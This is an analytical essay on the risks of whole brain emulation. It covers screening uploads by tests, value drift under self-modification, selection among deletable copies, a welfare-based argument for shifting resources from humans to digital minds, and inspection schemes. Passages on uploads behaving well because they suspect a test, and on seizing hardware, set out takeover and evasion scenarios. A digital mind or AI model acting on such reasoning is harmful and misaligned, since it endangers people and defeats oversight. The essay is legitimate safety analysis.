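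Uploads have an advantage over human rulers because others can test them first. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers inspect the software. Suppose that one candidate in 20 would abuse great power, and that the tests reject 90 per cent of the dangerous candidates and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 5 dangerous and 760 harmless ones would pass, so the chance of choosing a dangerous one would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

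The tests could include a long period in power. Running a thousand times faster than a biological brain, a copy of the upload could rule a simulated country for ten years of its own time in less than four days. The copy might suspect a test and behave well, though the testers could start fresh copies that remembered none of the earlier attempts. A harder problem is that the upload would pass the tests as a human and might then modify itself until it was no longer human.

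### Keeping values through self-modification

Den Otter planned to test each change on a slow copy of himself. This would reveal obvious insanity, but small losses are harder to notice. Suppose each round of changes has a one per cent chance of destroying the upload's concern for people without anyone noticing. The chance that its concern survives 100 rounds is then 37 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, the upload would have to reduce the risk to about one in a thousand per round.

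The upload judging each change to its mind has also been altered by the changes before it. An upload that has come to care slightly less about people will be slightly less worried about caring even less. It could avoid this by keeping a saved copy of the original person and asking that copy to approve every change. But the copy would eventually have to judge a mind it couldn't understand, and it might also reject changes that the original person would have welcomed after a few more years of thought.

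Yudkowsky thought human minds were far too messy to upgrade safely. They did not evolve to cope with changes to their basic design, so he expected them to go insane much more often than an AI designed to be upgraded. His comparison looks less favourable to AI now, because today's leading systems are large trained networks that researchers only partly understand, rather than the clean designs he had in mind, though this doesn't make a human brain any easier to rewrite.

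In September 1999 Yudkowsky argued that if den Otter could keep any of his motives after uploading, selfish or otherwise, the same method could produce a reliably benevolent superintelligence. This follows if the method can preserve whatever motives a mind has. But self-protection might survive only because each new version of the mind finds it useful. The conclusion would not follow in that case, because concern for people would have to be preserved deliberately.

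An upload's values could change even if nobody redesigned it. A brain model that included the wiring but left out hormones might preserve a person's memories but change how the upload felt about them. Values could also change over time. An upload running a thousand times faster than its biological friends would experience a thousand years during one of theirs and would rarely hear from them by its own clock. Few human attachments have had to last even a century with so little contact.

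An upload might also change what gives it satisfaction. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, expects some minds to alter their own reward mechanisms to gain more reward over time, and warns that a mind without a fixed purpose can become nihilistic. An upload that could be content whenever it liked might lose interest in other people. It might also lose interest in taking their land, unless it wanted more hardware to protect or increase its contentment.

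The safest choice for a well-meaning upload may be to avoid becoming a superintelligence itself. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Shulman, describes brain emulation as "not a stable resting point" but as something that might help people build safe AI. Uploads could run fast and do that research with ordinary human minds. This would avoid the dangers of rewriting a brain, but the resulting AI would never have been human.

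### Selection among copies

Even if every upload kept its values, the mix of values in the population could change. Hanson warned in *If Uploads Come First* that fast, cheap copying could once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force. Shulman applies this to groups of related uploads he calls superorganisms, whose members are willing to be deleted for the sake of the group's shared aims.

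This willingness to be deleted would be profitable. A superorganism could save a copy of one member when she was rested and concentrating well. For each short task, it could run a duplicate of that copy and delete it before it got tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. The group could also try out training methods or software changes on millions of copies, keep the best result and delete the others. Uploads that insisted on living would miss out on these gains. In a market where copies earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, even a modest advantage for the superorganism might price them out.

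Such uploads could be ordinary people. Some would believe they survive as long as a similar copy does. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might think of themselves as soldiers who give their lives for a cause.

A superorganism could be dangerous to people even if none of its members was cruel. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would completely destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but no worse than everyday deletion for a superorganism, because it could replace the dead as soon as it had new hardware. Since it would hardly mind losing members, it would also have less to gain from a peaceful deal.

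In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values have always worked better in small groups than in large ones. Members of a firm share more values than citizens of a nation. Uploads that specialise in different jobs would become less alike, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned into one mind. Deleting them after an hour would keep their values stable but also slow innovation. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains more cheaply, especially because an upload could agree, before being copied, to the terms of its copies' lives. He expected groups with shared values to be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason why one would take over the world.

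His objection is strong against a single worldwide superorganism, but selection could still favour uncaring uploads without one. How fast this happens depends on how much growth the caring uploads give up. Suppose that 999 uploads care about people and one does not. Both groups multiply, but the caring group grows more slowly because it spends some of its income on people. The uncaring group has room to double 44 times, which is the number of doublings it would take to get from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output.

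| Growth rate given up by the caring uploads | Doublings until the uncaring group is equally large | Uncaring share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 996 | 0.14% |
| 10% | 100 | 2% |
| 25% | 40 | 67% |
| 50% | 20 | 99.98% |

The figures are the same whether a doubling takes a week or ten years. If caring about people slows growth by only a few per cent, the uploads reach the limit of the Sun's output long before selection has replaced the caring ones. But if the caring uploads pause their expansion once to keep Earth habitable, and fall seven doublings behind, the uncaring share rises to 11 per cent at the end, however little caring slows growth afterwards.

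Selection therefore seems weak during the window, unless caring takes a lot of resources. It could become much stronger afterwards, when uploads can no longer all grow and have to take hardware from each other. Shulman expects that superorganisms will then be under strong pressure to adopt risky changes to their minds, even ones that might cause insanity or alter their values, because those that refuse may no longer be able to pay for their hardware. He cites Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* for the worst outcome, a population that has lost happiness, humour and even consciousness.

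### A moral reason to displace people

The danger discussed so far comes from a loss of goodwill, but an upload could also keep its concern for others, extend it to everyone equally and conclude that biological people should give up resources to digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains this reasoning, using the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources.

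Digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. They need no food, housing or medicine. A designer could leave out the boredom and tolerance that wear out human pleasures. Their pleasures might also be stronger than any that people can feel. Evolution had reason to make pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. If welfare means getting what one wants, a digital mind could want things that are easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars.

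In one example, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. An upload that wants to maximize total welfare, and thinks a month of either kind of life is equally good, would prefer to support the digital minds. If it followed this reasoning to the end, it would transfer all resources to them and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful.

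The example describes mature technology, and early uploads might be much less efficient. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person. If a mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, an H100 can run two minds at about 350 watts each. On Sandberg and Bostrom's low estimate, one upload needs about 350,000 watts, as much as 140 people use. An impartial upload that needed this much power would favour the people. This motive for displacing people could therefore be absent at first and appear as chips improve, even if the upload's morals never change.

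The conclusion also depends on several moral assumptions. One is that creating a new happy mind is as good as helping somebody who already exists. Many philosophers reject this, and some hold that morality gives us reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create new happy people. On that view, an upload has no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and has a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. But the view gives those people little protection once somebody has created super-beneficiaries, who then exist too and have claims of their own.

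Another assumption is that taking what belongs to others is permissible if it does more good. A believer in property rights would reject this. But Shulman and Bostrom show that people could lose almost everything even under rules they now consider fair. Suppose a government pays each of eight billion people $1,000 a year, for a total of $8 trillion. If eight trillion uploads gain an equal right to the money, everyone's share falls to about a dollar. Uploads might be able to live on that, but people couldn't. With equal votes, the uploads could also rewrite the property laws.

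The upload must also assume that digital minds have experiences. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that they might not be conscious, in which case replacing people would destroy what makes life worth living. An upload could hardly settle this by examining itself, because a faithful copy of a brain would say it was conscious, as the original did, whether or not it was.

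Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy almost everyone. Digital super-beneficiaries would get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who only wants to maximise total welfare would consider this split 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, since they would still be enormously rich.

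The compromise also protects an upload against moral error. Suppose the upload scores each outcome from 0 to 100 under both moral views, and is 90 per cent sure that only total welfare counts. Giving everything to digital minds then has an expected score of 90, and the compromise about 99. Giving them everything would be better only if the upload was more than 99.98 per cent sure. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that some methods of handling moral uncertainty give much more weight to the view with the larger stakes. An upload using such a method might still give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if it thought this was probably wrong.

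### What a well-meaning upload could do during the window

Reserving one ten-thousandth of all resources for people would protect them only after uploads had expanded into space. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that strikes Earth, so people could live very well on it. But one ten-thousandth of Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, which could grow enough wheat for only about 19 million people. Before then, a well-meaning upload would have to reserve enough land, energy and clean water for everybody, whatever share of the total that took.

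It might also offer to upload everyone. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for each mind, running eight billion people would take 200 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If supply kept doubling every nine months and nobody used it for anything else, there would be enough in a little under six years. Scanning everyone would take much longer unless somebody found a far faster method. The upload could pay to preserve the brains of people who died before their turn.

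The offer would be fair only if people could safely refuse it. Many people would agree with den Otter that a scan merely produces a copy. If wages fell below what a biological person needs to live, those people would have to choose between starving and a procedure they believed would kill them. An upload that respected their wishes would therefore have to secure their income before the labour market collapsed.

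The superintelligence would also have to deal with how many copies the new uploads made. Shulman and Bostrom compare such copying to having a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. People with such a machine would surely limit its use, for example by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. Similar limits on copying uploads need not be unfair.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest making the arrangement last by creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They defend shaping what these minds want partly by arguing that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and there may be no obvious default. This defence doesn't work for uploads, which already have the preferences of the people they came from. Altering those preferences without consent would be closer to brainwashing, though a project could choose volunteers who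 already supported the arrangement.

All of these policies require power over other uploads. A charitable upload with little power can't stop a ruthless one from buying up the land, so its goodwill gives it a reason to gain a lead over the others and keep it. It may also delay uploading other people because it doesn't trust them. It would then treat possible rivals much as den Otter expected a selfish upload to, though it would treat biological people far better.

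### Uploading many people at once

Den Otter believed that synchronised uploading would make this race unnecessary, and that even people outside the project would benefit. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted, den Otter wrote that if the uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect humans, and the others probably wouldn't risk a deadly conflict over it. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than if an AI had taken over. He put the chance of survival at more than 10 per cent for everyone, and up to 50 per cent for those who uploaded.

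Yudkowsky thought that personalities would most likely change beyond recognition. In that case a large group offers little protection, because its members may all use the same upgrade and lose their concern for people together. A large group protects better against the risk of choosing a dangerous person to upload. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, a group of 100 will almost certainly include at least one dangerous member, but about 95 others can try to restrain those who are dangerous. A single upload would have only a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, but there would be nobody to restrain it if it was.

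The members of the group would also have to start at almost exactly the same moment. At a thousand times the speed of a biological brain, a member who started one day early would have 2.7 subjective years to prepare, and even a one-minute lead would give him nearly 17 hours. Testing is also a problem, because someone must go through the procedure before the group can rely on it. Yudkowsky pointed out in June 1999 that speeding up the first successful upload might be enough to bring about everything the others feared.

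Shulman describes how groups that distrust each other might keep an agreement of this kind. Each contributes copies to a joint inspection team, which watches for cheating everywhere. Any member can raise the alarm independently, but messages to the outside must be short and public so that nobody can leak secrets. After each inspection, the team returns to its saved state and forgets what it saw. Such teams could check that everyone kept to the same speed and made only approved changes. They could also protect people who have not uploaded, if the agreement covered them. But the same methods would let a dictatorship assign an inspector to every citizen and never worry that its officials might change their minds.

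A large group of uploads might start running at nearly the same time without any agreement. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before anybody fully understands how they work. Many scans would then be available when researchers solved the last problem, so the first population of uploads would be larger. They consider this prediction weaker than their main one, which is that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, while slow processors still make its effects gradual. Computing power has grown greatly since 2014, so some of the advantage of slow processors has probably gone.

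Their result also depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors from theft, uploads have to pay for the hardware they use, and open research makes emulation safer. But if processors are easy to steal, one ruthless upload could seize enough to overwhelm a much larger group that started at the same moment, and open research might only help it do so. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect security to be good enough, so they favour developing emulation in the open.
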